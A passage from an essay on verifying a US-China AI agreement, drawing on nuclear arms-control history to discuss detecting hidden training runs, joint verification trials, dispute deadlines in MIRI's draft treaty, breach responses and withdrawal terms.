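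No scientist had calculated, or could have calculated, that seven inspections were enough and three too few. In an invented example, 20 tremors a year look suspicious. If one of them is a secret test, three inspections have a 15 percent chance of finding it and seven have a 35 percent chance. If five are tests, the chance of finding at least one is 60 percent with three inspections and 92 percent with seven. Experts can work out these percentages, but a government has to decide which of them it can accept and how much spying it will tolerate in return.

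Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions but politicians decide what counts as adequate. Some also exploit honest doubts, as happened in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed ideal conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed how hard the digging would be and how much a state would lose if it were caught.

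We can expect the same quarrel over an AI agreement. Estimates of how many small sites a hidden training run would need already differ by a factor of more than 30. Supporters will quote the highest estimate, which makes evasion look expensive, and opponents can answer that even one successful evasion would be a disaster. Daley warns that some demands for better verification will really be attempts to defeat the agreement.

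Governments can limit this by agreeing on the standard before they argue about methods. The IAEA aims for timely detection of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is eight kilograms. An AI standard might be a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^26 operations within 30 days of its start. Critics could still call that too weak, but they would have to name a better figure and accept the inspections it requires. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban also left out underground tests, which they couldn't check, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades. Excluding weapons software from an AI agreement has the same drawback, because states could go on developing it.

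### Trials before a treaty

In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to the Nevada Test Site to measure the power of an American nuclear explosion with their own equipment. American scientists did the same at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan a month later. Both governments wanted to know whether their methods could enforce a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had signed but did not ratify until 1990. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control and see similar room for rivals to cooperate on AI. Steiger (2019) reports in *Joint Verification Experiment* that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to talk to American physicists in person.

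The same approach would suit AI. American and Chinese engineers could put power sensors and a traffic recorder on a few racks of older chips, run a model that anyone can download, and take turns trying to hide a training run from each other. Neither side would have to reveal any secrets. They would learn how often the equipment misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm, figures that negotiators would otherwise have to guess. Each side would also learn something about how to evade the equipment. Daley suggests that a panel of people both sides trust should keep the details confidential but publish its conclusions, with their margins of error.

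Some of this work has begun, though not between rivals. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s that records network traffic and reruns part of the workload. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test cluster on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Its independence is the most valuable feature of either project, because both firms benefit if the field looks promising.

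Panda and McKeon advise technical experts to prepare now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange among verification experts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November by Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries might develop verification methods that both trust. The history of the 1996 nuclear test ban supports an early start. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the ban's monitoring system. Verification methods for AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, because none of the chips, models or training methods in question existed two decades ago.

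### Disputes and violations

MIRI's draft sets short deadlines for disputes. A state has to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If sensors flagged a 40-day run on its third day, an explanation would be due on the eighth and inspectors could enter on the ninth, about a month before the run ended. But that assumes the council agrees to the inspection at once, and the draft sets no deadline for it to decide.

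Separating questions of fact from questions of politics would help. A technical panel could decide by majority whether a chip count was wrong, and governments would still decide what to do about it. Some disputes have to stay out of the regime. The Open Skies commission deadlocked over who owned two regions of Georgia, and an AI agreement could deadlock over Taiwan, the home of TSMC. MIRI's draft points to a way around this. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Beijing might tolerate a similar arrangement for chips, since it wouldn't require anyone to recognize Taiwan as a state.

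Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one. He suggests responses that can escalate, such as more inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. MIRI's draft goes much further, allowing demands to surrender hardware, then sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on another state's AI facilities. Those penalties are meant to enforce a ban on superintelligence. In an agreement on mutual observation, the threat of an attack would again make the listed sites targets.

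When one state violates an inspection agreement, the other should receive extra visits. An undeclared training run might, for example, double the other side's quota for two years. The offender could refuse, but then everyone would see it break a second rule it had accepted. Extra visits are a better remedy than the usual diplomatic response of withholding something in return. When Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, the United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii, and each side saw less of the other just as suspicion was growing.

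### Updating the rules and leaving

Chemical weapons have changed so little that inspectors can still largely use the procedures of 1997, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The Open Skies treaty sensibly allowed its commission to approve new kinds of sensors without an amendment, though only by consensus.

MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Larger revisions would go to the council, and a review conference would meet every three years. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it falls sixteenfold between conferences. The parties could instead write a falling threshold into the agreement and require a joint decision to stop it from falling. The threshold would then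 still roughly track the technology if the parties deadlocked.

A state that wants to leave MIRI's agreement has to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters. No great power is likely to accept losing its clusters, and a regime that only observes has less need to require it. Monitoring during the notice period matters more than the period's length. A 100-megawatt site could complete nine 40-day runs in 12 months, so the sensors have to keep working until the last day. The remaining party would then have a year to prepare for losing them.

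If a state left an AI agreement, both sides would keep what they had already learned. A state could join, spend three years learning where its rival's most important data centers are and how they get their power, and then leave. The parties can reduce this risk only at the start, by keeping the layout of buildings and power supplies out of the inspectors' reports.
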